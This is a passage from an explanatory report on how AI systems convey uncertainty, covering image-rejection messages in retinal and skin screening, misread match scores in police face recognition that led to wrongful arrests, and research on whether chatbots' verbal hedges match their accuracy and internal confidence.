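A message that names the cause of the problem can also give the next step, which a bare "confidence: 40%" cannot.

| Cause | Possible message |
|---|---|
| Dark or blurred photograph | Too dark to read. Please retake it. |
| Narrow pupil | Use eye drops, then retake the photograph. |
| Clouded lens | Another photograph may not help. Arrange an eye examination. |
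| Unfamiliar image | This may be a condition the tool doesn't cover. Ask a dermatologist. |
| Close call between known conditions | Could be eczema or psoriasis. A clinician should examine the skin. |

IDx-DR already does part of this. When it rejects photographs, it indicates whether the problem is the area they cover or their quality, and it recommends eye drops if retakes fail. In the 2018 trial, most participants who needed a retry eventually got a result. The trial did not compare this feedback with a plain score, so the eye drops and extra attempts may explain most of that success.

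The Thai study is the best evidence here of how users react to a rejection, but it didn't compare different messages either. It suggests that telling users why an image was rejected is not enough if they can't fix the problem. A nurse in a badly lit room may already know that the photograph is too dark. Having a specialist review the image before the patient travels would help more than a clearer message.

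A Spanish tool called NaIA-RD gives general practitioners separate scores for disease and image quality. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports an evaluation with over 42,000 patients in which the doctors detected more disease after the tool was introduced. The evaluation compared results before and after the whole tool was introduced, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separating the scores. A trial could measure that effect by giving some doctors both scores and others a single combined score, then counting useful retakes and unnecessary referrals.

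Software that explains why it won't judge an image also has to identify the cause correctly. A detector that flags an unfamiliar image usually can't tell a new disease from a pen mark, so advising the user to ask a dermatologist is safer than giving an explanation the software can't support.

### What US device labels must disclose

FDA's regulation for retinal diagnostic software, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires labels, which include the instructions for use, to explain how to obtain good images and warn about factors that reduce image quality. The labels must also warn users not to screen for diseases outside the device's approved use.

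In the IDx-DR trial, eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, so a patient whose result is "not detected" could still have glaucoma. The FDA authorised the system only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in general in January 2025. It recommends that labels describe a device's inputs and known limitations, but guidance is not binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, below the agency's priorities for the year.

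Manufacturers can also get advance approval for plans to make certain software updates. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that these plans must include labelling or notification requirements for the changes. Clinics would need such a notice if an update tightened the image-quality threshold, because the change could sharply increase the number of patients they have to refer.

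## Match scores in police face recognition

The eye-screening systems in the previous section can decline to give a result, but police often set up face searches to return a list of people every time, even when the person they want is not in the database. Each face on the list may come with a score, such as 93%, that is easily mistaken for the chance of a correct match.

### From two photographs to a score

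A face recognition system finds the face in a photograph and uses a neural network to convert it into a list of numbers called a template. To compare two photographs, the system calculates a similarity score, which measures how close their templates are. The system's owner chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores at or above it counts as a match. In a police search, the system compares the probe, a photograph of an unknown person, with every photograph in a database.

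The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition algorithms for years. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), their scores "cannot be understood as probabilities of match". Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, while others use 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000.

NIST's Patrick Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports that one recent algorithm gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and another gave it 0.4118. Both scores indicate strong matches, because with each algorithm fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. An algorithm from 2014 gave the pair 0.562, which looks better than 0.4118, but one in 500 pairs of different people score that high with that algorithm, so the match failed. Putting scores on a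 scale of 0 to 100 and adding a percent sign doesn't turn them into probabilities.

### Why 99% is not a 99% chance

Suppose a system shows "99%" for scores that only one in 10,000 pairs of different people reach. That rate is the false match rate. A search of 100,000 other people's faces will then produce about 10 false candidates. Suppose also that the wanted person is in the database half the time, and that the system finds them 95% of the time when they are. The average search produces 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 true candidates, so

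share of candidates who are the right person = 0.475 / (0.475 + 10) ≈ 4.5%

An officer who receives a match needs to know how likely the matched person is to be innocent. That depends on how many innocent people the system searched, as well as on the false match rate, which is how often an innocent person would match.

| False match rate | Other faces searched | False candidates per search | Candidates who are the right person |
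|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 1 in 1 million | 12 million | 12 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 12 million | 0.12 | 80% |

The table keeps the 95% hit rate throughout, which overstates the hit rate at stricter thresholds because they miss more true matches. Grother notes that some algorithms hold false positives roughly constant as the database grows, so the simple multiplication doesn't apply to them.

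Small databases can also produce false alarms if the system runs enough searches. In Grother's example, a casino checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million comparisons, it should expect five false alarms a day.

### The Rekognition test

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare members of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The service falsely matched 28 members with people in the photographs (Snow, 2018). People of colour made up 39% of the false matches but 20% of Congress (Connecticut Public, 2018).

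The ACLU used Rekognition's default similarity threshold of 80%. According to The Washington Times (2018), Amazon replied that 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs and chairs, but that police should use 99%.

A higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches, as Amazon said, but neither percentage is a probability. The 80% setting didn't mean that four in five matches would be right, since all 28 were wrong, or that one innocent person in five would match. Comparing 535 members with 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so the test produced roughly one false match per 480,000 comparisons. At that rate, searching for one person among 12 million faces would return about 25 wrong people. With a larger database, the default setting could therefore produce many more false candidates per search than it did in the ACLU's test.

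### What a threshold does in a UK police system

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory of the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer in the database and 3,914 without.

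| Threshold | Found when present | Any false candidate when absent | Same, white men | Same, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 71.6% |

When the volunteer was in the database and no threshold was set, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But if half of all wanted people are missing from a database, the top candidate is still wrong in half of all searches.

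The same score is also stronger evidence for some demographic groups than for others. Suppose again that the wanted person is in the database half the time. When a search at a threshold of 0.70 returns someone, the chance that the wanted person is in the database is 92% if the probe image shows a white man, but 58% if it shows a Black woman. An overall error rate would hide this difference, just as good average calibration can hide poor calibration within a group.

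The test conditions were favourable because the volunteers' photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from CCTV. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so false candidates are probably more common there at any given threshold.

Poor photographs can make false matches more likely and true matches harder to find. Grother gives an example of a face only 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against the wrong person. This is another case of an out-of-distribution input producing a confident-looking result.

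### The dispute over the UK threshold

According to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the algorithm was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned potential matches from 56% to 14%.

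That fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed all the false candidates and only about 8% of the true ones, so many of the lost leads may have been false. But true matches from blurred CCTV images get lower scores than those from NPL's photographs, so a strict threshold would remove more of them. The police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost leads against other evidence.

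The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use, so outsiders cannot tell which row of NPL's table is closest to current practice. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match.

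The Cognitec version dates from 2020. The company has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says has no statistically significant bias. The algorithm intended for the new national service is from Idemia, according to the Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025).

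London's live face recognition shows that a threshold's numerical value is a poor guide to reliability. The system uses a different algorithm and a threshold of only 0.6, yet 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Still, Wilding and Boffey describe a London man who says police detained him for 30 minutes after a false alert.

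### What the latest NIST tests show

The best algorithms are now very good at finding people who are in the database. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with later photographs. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score, even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm came first in most of the scenarios in the rankings NIST published in August 2026.

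Error rates for some algorithms still differ widely between groups. In NIST's December 2025 explainer, one algorithm returned false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to err but does not explain most of the gap. Grother shows that a 2023 algorithm, used with a single threshold, had a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for young Polish men and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

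Better photographs would not remove these gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives occur mainly because different people's faces are anatomically similar, and that they occur even with pristine images. Some groups get higher match scores overall, possibly because the training data included too few of their faces. The gaps are not inevitable, though, as NIST (2019) found that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

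### What officers saw before wrongful arrests

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, but prosecutors dropped the charge. Dillon is now suing. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his account of how a face search led to the arrest. No court has yet tested that account, and the Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment to Jacksonville Today (2026).

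According to the complaint, an officer photographed a computer screen that was playing the security footage, and a sergeant at another agency ran the search with those dim, angled pictures. The investigator's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features". The complaint alleges that the sergeant left out how many other candidates the search had returned, their scores and how poor the photographs were. The investigator told Dillon on the phone, "I'm convinced it's you", and later copied the 93% into the arrest warrant application.

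A restaurant manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and said she was "100%" sure. Her identification was not independent of the software's match, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. The police had chosen the other five because they resembled Dillon. An innocent lookalike tends to stand out in such a lineup, so the witness may repeat the software's mistake. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the US after false face matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup.

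The number was even more misleading in a 2023 arrest at the Peppermill casino in Reno, where software indicated that Jason Killinger was a 100% match for a man the casino had barred for sleeping there. In body-camera footage described by Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, the officer conceded that Killinger might have a double but still cited the 100%. Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2026), writes in *Complaint* that the casino told police the software had "positively identified" the man.

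These cases show how officers can misread a score but not how often they do. Wrongful arrests become known mainly through lawsuits and news reports, and nobody has a comparable count of searches that led police to the right person.

### Alternatives to a percentage

Police could remove the scores and show only a list of similar faces. NIST considers lists without a threshold appropriate for investigations in which people review the closest faces. Removing the scores would prevent anyone from writing "93% match" in a warrant, but it would also hide weak results, and officers might treat the first face on the list as the answer. In a 2015 Jacksonville case that the ACLU describes, the software gave a man a low match score, but an analyst still presented him to officers as the likely culprit.

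A threshold lets the system return no faces, which is useful when the wanted person may not be in the database. Grother describes a version from Clearview AI that starts with a high threshold. If the search finds nobody, the investigator can lower the threshold and check each resulting face as a separate lead.

Human review is a limited safeguard because people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. The ACLU cites average error rates of about 30% for professional examiners in simulated searches. Grother thinks people may do better than software at ruling someone out from a small feature that appears in only one image. Dillon told the investigator about a scar running from his hairline to his nose, but the complaint alleges that nobody checked the footage for it.

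An error rate for the database being searched would be more informative than a similarity score. A report to an officer might read: "When the wanted person was not in this database, 33 of 100 test searches still returned someone this similar." The tests would need to use photographs of similar quality and, where error rates differ between demographic groups, people in the same group. The officer still would not know the chance that this candidate is the right person, because that also depends on how often wanted people are in the database.

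Police could try to estimate the chance that a match is correct from past cases, but the outcomes of those cases can be misleading. A false match can influence a witness or contribute to a guilty plea, which then seems to confirm the match. Tests with volunteers avoid this problem because the researchers already know who is in each photograph.

Requiring corroborating evidence protects people even when an officer misreads the score. In the example with 100,000 faces, a candidate starts with a 4.5% chance of being the right person. Suppose police then find evidence that is 100 times as likely if the candidate is guilty as if they are innocent, such as phone records that place them at the scene. That evidence raises the chance to about 83%. A lineup barely changes the 4.5% if witnesses would pick out a lookalike almost as often as the culprit.

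A rule that only calls a match "a lead" is too vague. Jacksonville Beach already had such a rule, but according to the ACLU it didn't specify what further evidence officers needed. Detroit and Indiana go further and forbid arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo lineup.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed after a false match. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also found good reason to think that the warrant would have failed if the detective had fully explained how he identified him. The detective denies wrongdoing.

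## How chatbots' hedges compare with their accuracy

A face search gives police a number that looks like a probability, whereas a chatbot mostly gives its users words such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". Researchers who want to compare those words with the chatbot's accuracy have to turn them into probabilities first. They also estimate the model's internal confidence, because a chatbot that words its doubts badly needs a different repair from one whose model is confidently wrong. The comparison has five steps:

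1. Ask many questions with known answers, and save each reply as a user would see it.
2. Estimate the model's internal confidence in each answer.
3. Convert the wording of each reply into a probability, using people's ratings of similar phrases.
4. Mark each answer right or wrong.
5. Compare wording with accuracy, internal confidence with accuracy, and wording with internal confidence.

Suppose the chatbot in the bridge example writes that the bridge "probably" opened in 1931. The measurements might look like this:

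| Measurement | Result for this reply |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 84% |
| Agreement among ten repeated answers | 60% |
| Percentage the model writes when asked | 85% |
| Average human rating of "probably" | 70% |
| Correct answer | 1936, so the reply is wrong |

Marking errors can make a model look overconfident when its confident, correct answers are counted as wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 100 trivia questions to two models, and automatic marking counted seven correct answers as wrong. For example, one answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly given eight. After the researchers fixed these errors and dropped one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude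 Sonnet 5.

### Estimating internal confidence

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret on multiple-choice questions. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the researcher keeps only the probabilities for the letters A to D and rescales them to add up to 100%. If the four letters get 48%, 16%, 10% and 6%, they total 80%, so the model's confidence in A is 48/80 = 60%.

Free text has no fixed list of options, so a common method averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer instead. But high probabilities on easy words can hide a low one on the important word. In "It opened in 1931", the model might give 99% to each of the first three words and only 40% to the year, the word most likely to be wrong. The average would still be 84%. Another method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. Confidence is then the probability of "true"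 divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

Outsiders can measure how often a model's repeated answers agree even when the product hides token probabilities, because they need only the replies. However, they must decide which replies mean the same thing and pay for every repeat. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is cheaper. That percentage is a form of expressed confidence, but researchers often use it to estimate the model's internal confidence.

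The methods rank differently from one study to the next. In multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, token probabilities ranked first and written percentages last. The written percentages clustered on multiples of five, and some were below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess among four options. The prompt also affected the token probabilities, whose average expected calibration error was 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter and 0.28 when it also asked for a hedge and gave examples.

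Meyer and colleagues found that written percentages separated right answers from wrong ones very well, while agreement did much worse:

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage written with the answer | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Percentage requested afterwards | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with three repeated answers | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Agreement between repeated answers is a weak guide to accuracy partly because three repeats allow only four possible scores, so many answers tie. More importantly, a model can repeat the same mistake, as in the bridge example. All three repeats matched the original answer for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight, including a wrong claim about where ambulances originated. These shares are rough because there were so few errors.

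Written percentages also vary with how the chatbot is asked for them. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request, or asked for the chance that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 100%, the stated confidence in the same answer changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. These changes alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. A product that warns users when confidence is below 80% would warn about different answers depending on how its developer phrased a hidden prompt.

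The good results for written percentages may also depend on the questions being easy, since both models answered over 90% of them correctly. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Good calibration on trivia is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on specialist questions.

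### A hedge covers a range of probabilities

To turn hedges into numbers, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined published surveys into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. In the table, "toss-up" is 50% and "definite" is 99%. But an average rating hides how much readers differ. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, note that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%. If half of readers chose each, the average would be 50%, the same as for "toss-up", even though hardly any reader would take the phrase to mean that.

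Terranova and colleagues therefore asked raters for the lowest and highest probability of being right that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. They then fitted a Beta distribution to the ranges for each phrase. This is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and for a given average it gets narrower as α + β grows. The researchers calculated the share of the area under a curve that fell inside each rater's range. For each phrase, they chose the curve with the largest product of these shares.

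Suppose the best curve for "probably" has α = 7 and β = 3. Its average is 70%, and about 51% of the curve falls within the range chosen by a rater who answered 60–80%. About 9% lies below 50% and 26% lies above 80%, so some readers would think an answer marked "probably" was more likely to be wrong than right, while others would expect it to be right more than 80% of the time.

That spread does harm even when the average is right. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct, and readers take the same word to mean different probabilities, their average Brier score is

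(mean reading − q)² + variance of the readings + q(1 − q)

If 70% of "probably" answers are correct, the mean reading matches q, so its term is zero. The variance of the curve still adds 0.019, compared with 0.006 from the chatbot's overconfidence in the first section's example. Converting "probably" to a single 70% would omit the 0.019 and make the wording look better than it is.

The published ratings probably understate how much people differ in interpreting the same phrase. Terranova and colleagues excluded raters whose minimum for a high-certainty phrase was below 40% or whose maximum for a low-certainty phrase was above 60%. Tao and colleagues kept only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings, mainly those close to the average for their confidence level. These rules remove careless answers, but also those of people who really do read a phrase unusually.

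### Differences between languages

Terranova and colleagues collected ratings in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They used GPT-5 mini to write answers at four levels of confidence and selected 80 per language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave relatively high ratings to the phrases meant to sound least certain, and Japanese speakers gave relatively low ratings to those meant to sound most certain. The average range was 22 percentage points in Italian and 29 in Hindi.

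Raters also disagreed more about phrases in some languages. Their ranges split into separate groups for a quarter of the Japanese phrases, compared with 14% of the English ones. One Japanese example translates as "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now." Some raters seem to have read this double hedge as near-zero confidence and others as moderate doubt.

These differences are tentative because the study recruited only ten raters per language and kept seven to ten of them. Hindi had seven, so one person rating a phrase 35 points higher than everyone else would raise its average by 5 points. The phrases also differed between languages. The researchers checked samples by hand in English and Italian but checked the other languages by translating them back into English, so some gaps may come from odd phrasing rather than from how speakers read hedges.

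The comparison of models used 1,000 questions per language, so its language results are based on more data. English had the lowest calibration error, significantly lower than every other language except French. Models also answered more accurately in English, but the differences in calibration remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A developer who has tested a chatbot's hedges only in English therefore can't assume they work as well in Japanese, even if they are translated correctly.

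### Hedges compared with correct answers

Chatbots' hedges are much less useful when the prompt only asks a question than when it also asks for hedges. Tao and colleagues tested both kinds of prompt on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. They trained a small model on human ratings to convert each reply's wording into a probability.

| Model | ECE, plain question | ECE, asked to hedge | AUROC, plain question | AUROC, asked to hedge |
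|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The AUROC figures count a refusal as zero confidence, while ECE leaves refusals out. With plain questions, the wording of GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Asking the models to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 greatly and GPT-5 hardly at all. Newer models have replaced these, so the table is better evidence of how widely models vary than of how current chatbots perform.

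Asking models to hedge can also backfire. Duan and colleagues gave models a list of uncertainty phrases to use and scored the replies with their table of human ratings. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, AUROC was below 0.5, so more confident wording tended to go with wrong answers.

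Duan and colleagues responded by learning a separate value for each phrase from how often a model's answers containing it were correct. If a model's "possible" answers are right 90% of the time, "possible" counts as 90% for that model. This helps software detect errors, but it doesn't help someone reading the reply, who will still take "possible" in its ordinary sense. A check of what users are told should therefore use human ratings of what each phrase means.

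### What users think the model knows

In those ratings, people judged a phrase rather than the whole reply a user would see. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the US how likely a model's answers were to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers by reading the model's explanations, without seeing its internal confidence.

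The researchers had measured that confidence from token probabilities. They chose about 350 questions per model so that confidence ranged from low to high, which made each set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of its set correctly, compared with 85% of a larger sample.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people saw versions that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The table gives the results for both, but for the second it includes only cases where the wording matched the model's confidence.

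| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5: ECE, AUROC | PaLM 2: ECE, AUROC | GPT-4o mini: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal confidence | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.14, 0.78 |
| Users with ordinary explanations | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.29, 0.60 | 0.17, 0.59 |
| Users with matched wording | 0.15, 0.69 | 0.23, 0.65 | 0.11, 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as the difference in ECE between users and the model. It was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, whose answers people trusted too much, but only about 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gap, the matching difference in AUROC, was large for all three models. The models' token probabilities carried useful information about which answers were wrong, but people reading the explanations received little of it.

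Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging which were right. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the hedge, in about nine words. People trusted the long explanations most and the shortest version least. Across the three models, however, they distinguished right from wrong answers no better with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the shortest version (0.57).

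The researchers simulated the condition in which wording was linked to the model's confidence, although an announcement by UC Irvine (2025) gives the impression that participants saw it. They varied the wording regardless of confidence, then kept only the judgements where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" to 65% to 75%, and "sure" to anything higher. They chose these cut-offs because these gave the best results on the same data, which inflates the reported performance. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the ECE for GPT-3.5 was 0.20 and the AUROC was 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

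The content of the replies also changed, not just the hedge. The model was prompted to explain why it was unsure, so many replies included arguments against the answer. In one physics example, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen A, but its "not sure" explanation ended by saying the correct answer was D.

Judging the model's answers more accurately did not help people choose better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped people see which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to correct them. Someone who can look up a doubtful answer would probably benefit more.

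### Wording that matches internal confidence

Faithful calibration means that a reply's wording matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for it. For a reply with n claims, it is

F = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |D − C|

where D is how certain the wording of each claim sounds and C is the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. C usually comes from agreement among repeated answers. The bridge again shows how this differs from accuracy:

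| Reply | Correct? | Wording (D) | Internal confidence (C) | Faithfulness (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "It opened in 1931." | No | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "It probably opened in 1931." | No | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "It possibly opened in 1936." | Yes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Faithful wording can warn users only about uncertainty that the internal estimate detects. If a model wrongly answers 1931 every time it is asked, stating that year without a hedge is perfectly faithful, but the user gets no warning of the error. The unanimous errors that Meyer and colleagues found would fit this pattern.

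A chatbot that always sounds certain could get a high average score because its internal confidence is usually high. The standard version of the score therefore sorts replies into ten groups by internal confidence and gives each group equal weight. If the groups cover the whole range, a chatbot that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. In the 2024 tests, virtually all models answered decisively even when their internal confidence was low. Prompts that asked for uncertainty sometimes produced hedges, but the hedges didn't match the models' internal confidence.

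Gani and colleagues extended the faithfulness score to reasoning models in June 2026 by applying it to each step of the models' reasoning. Another language model rated how certain each step sounded, and its ratings of short texts agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.88). The two main reasoning models tested had average faithfulness scores between 0.66 and 0.78, depending on the model and on how the researchers estimated internal confidence.

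On the hardest questions, one model's wording matched its internal confidence fairly well even though most of its answers were wrong. The model, a small one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's reasoning), answered only 6% of a set of expert questions correctly. The certainty of its wording averaged 0.68, and its internal confidence, estimated from hidden states, averaged 0.71. Its faithfulness score was 0.76, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss how often the model was wrong.

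Whether the wording seems to track confidence also depends on how confidence is estimated. Across whole reasoning traces, the certainty of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement among repeated samples. The higher figure is not clearly the better guide, because token probabilities are affected by the wording of the text, including the hedges. All these scores describe the reasoning traces, and a product that shows users only the final answer could do better or worse.

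### Does training make chatbots sound sure?

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Steyvers and colleagues hypothesize that this training encourages overly convincing explanations, because people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, but their experiments didn't test this. Terranova and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Tian and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that reward models, which score answers during this training, tend to favour high confidence. Tests that reward guessing may also encourage models to sound confident.

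Terranova and colleagues compared models before and after instruction training. They found that training generally made internal confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of the confidence models stated in words or percentages, perhaps because the trained models were better at following the request to state it. This is evidence that training can disturb internal confidence, but it doesn't show that training makes wording more assertive.

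Training can also make a model's wording more cautious without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues used graduate-level questions to compare a Llama model with a version further trained on long reasoning examples. With the extra training, the certainty of the wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while internal confidence estimated from hidden states rose from 0.84 to 0.89. Faithfulness dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. The new model hesitated and corrected itself more often, apparently because it had learned the style of the examples.

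Steyvers and colleagues also suggest a cause that doesn't depend on human preferences. A model writes its explanation after committing to an answer, and each new word has to fit what comes before, so the explanation may naturally support the answer. If so, changing what human raters reward would only partly solve the problem.

### Prompting, retraining and rewriting

Prompting is the easiest correction to apply but the least dependable. The request that helped Claude Sonnet 4 did little for GPT-5. Gani and colleagues told reasoning models that they had good insight into their own confidence, which had helped other models. Accuracy improved, but faithfulness stayed about the same.

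Retraining has produced larger gains. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from a language model to each of about 5,650 questions and measured how often the other samples contradicted each one. They used these rates to estimate confidence in each answer and chose a matching hedge, such as "possible" for 40–55% confidence, "likely" for 55–70% and "very likely" for 80–90%. Another language model rewrote each answer to include its hedge, and the researchers trained the original model on the rewritten answers.

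Teaching three open models to report their own consistency raised faithfulness from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79, while a prompt asking for uncertainty reached only 0.55–0.59. Weaving the hedge into the answer worked better than adding a sentence such as "It is likely" after it. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points on the one model tested for side effects. Because the method relies on consistency, it needs no answer key, but it would also teach a model to write "certain" beside an error it always repeats.

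The retrained replies can also be awkward to read. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. The wording may match the model's confidence, but it gives the user a name while saying that the name is probably wrong. It would be clearer to say that the model doesn't know, and perhaps name a few candidates.

Tao and colleagues used a similar method on the open model Qwen3-8B. On one set of Google search questions, the AUROC of its wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the harder SimpleQA questions, AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 and ECE stayed near 0.76, even though the training examples came from other SimpleQA questions.

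Rewriting a chatbot's reply can correct its hedges without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence in each answer, then adjusted it with a curve fitted to answers they had already marked right or wrong. If answers with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time, the curve lowered 90% to about 70%. The system then looked up hedges whose range of interpretations best matched the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrote the reply with them.

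Rewriting cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three question sets when the confidence came from agreement among 20 repeated answers. It still helped when the researchers fitted the curve to one set and used it on another. However, the readers in these tests were three language models rather than people. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against Tao's human ratings, but a trial with users could give different results. Their paper also uses "faithfulness" to mean something else, which is how little a reader's beliefs would have to change on learning whether the answer was right.

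Rewriting uses answers marked right or wrong, so it can correct overconfidence that faithful wording would pass on. But, like the relabelling in the first section, it can't distinguish between answers with the same internal confidence. If 90% of a model's unanimous answers are correct, the right hedge for all of them is "very likely", including the wrong answer that the bridge opened in 1931.

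## How users respond to hedges, labels, percentages and highlights

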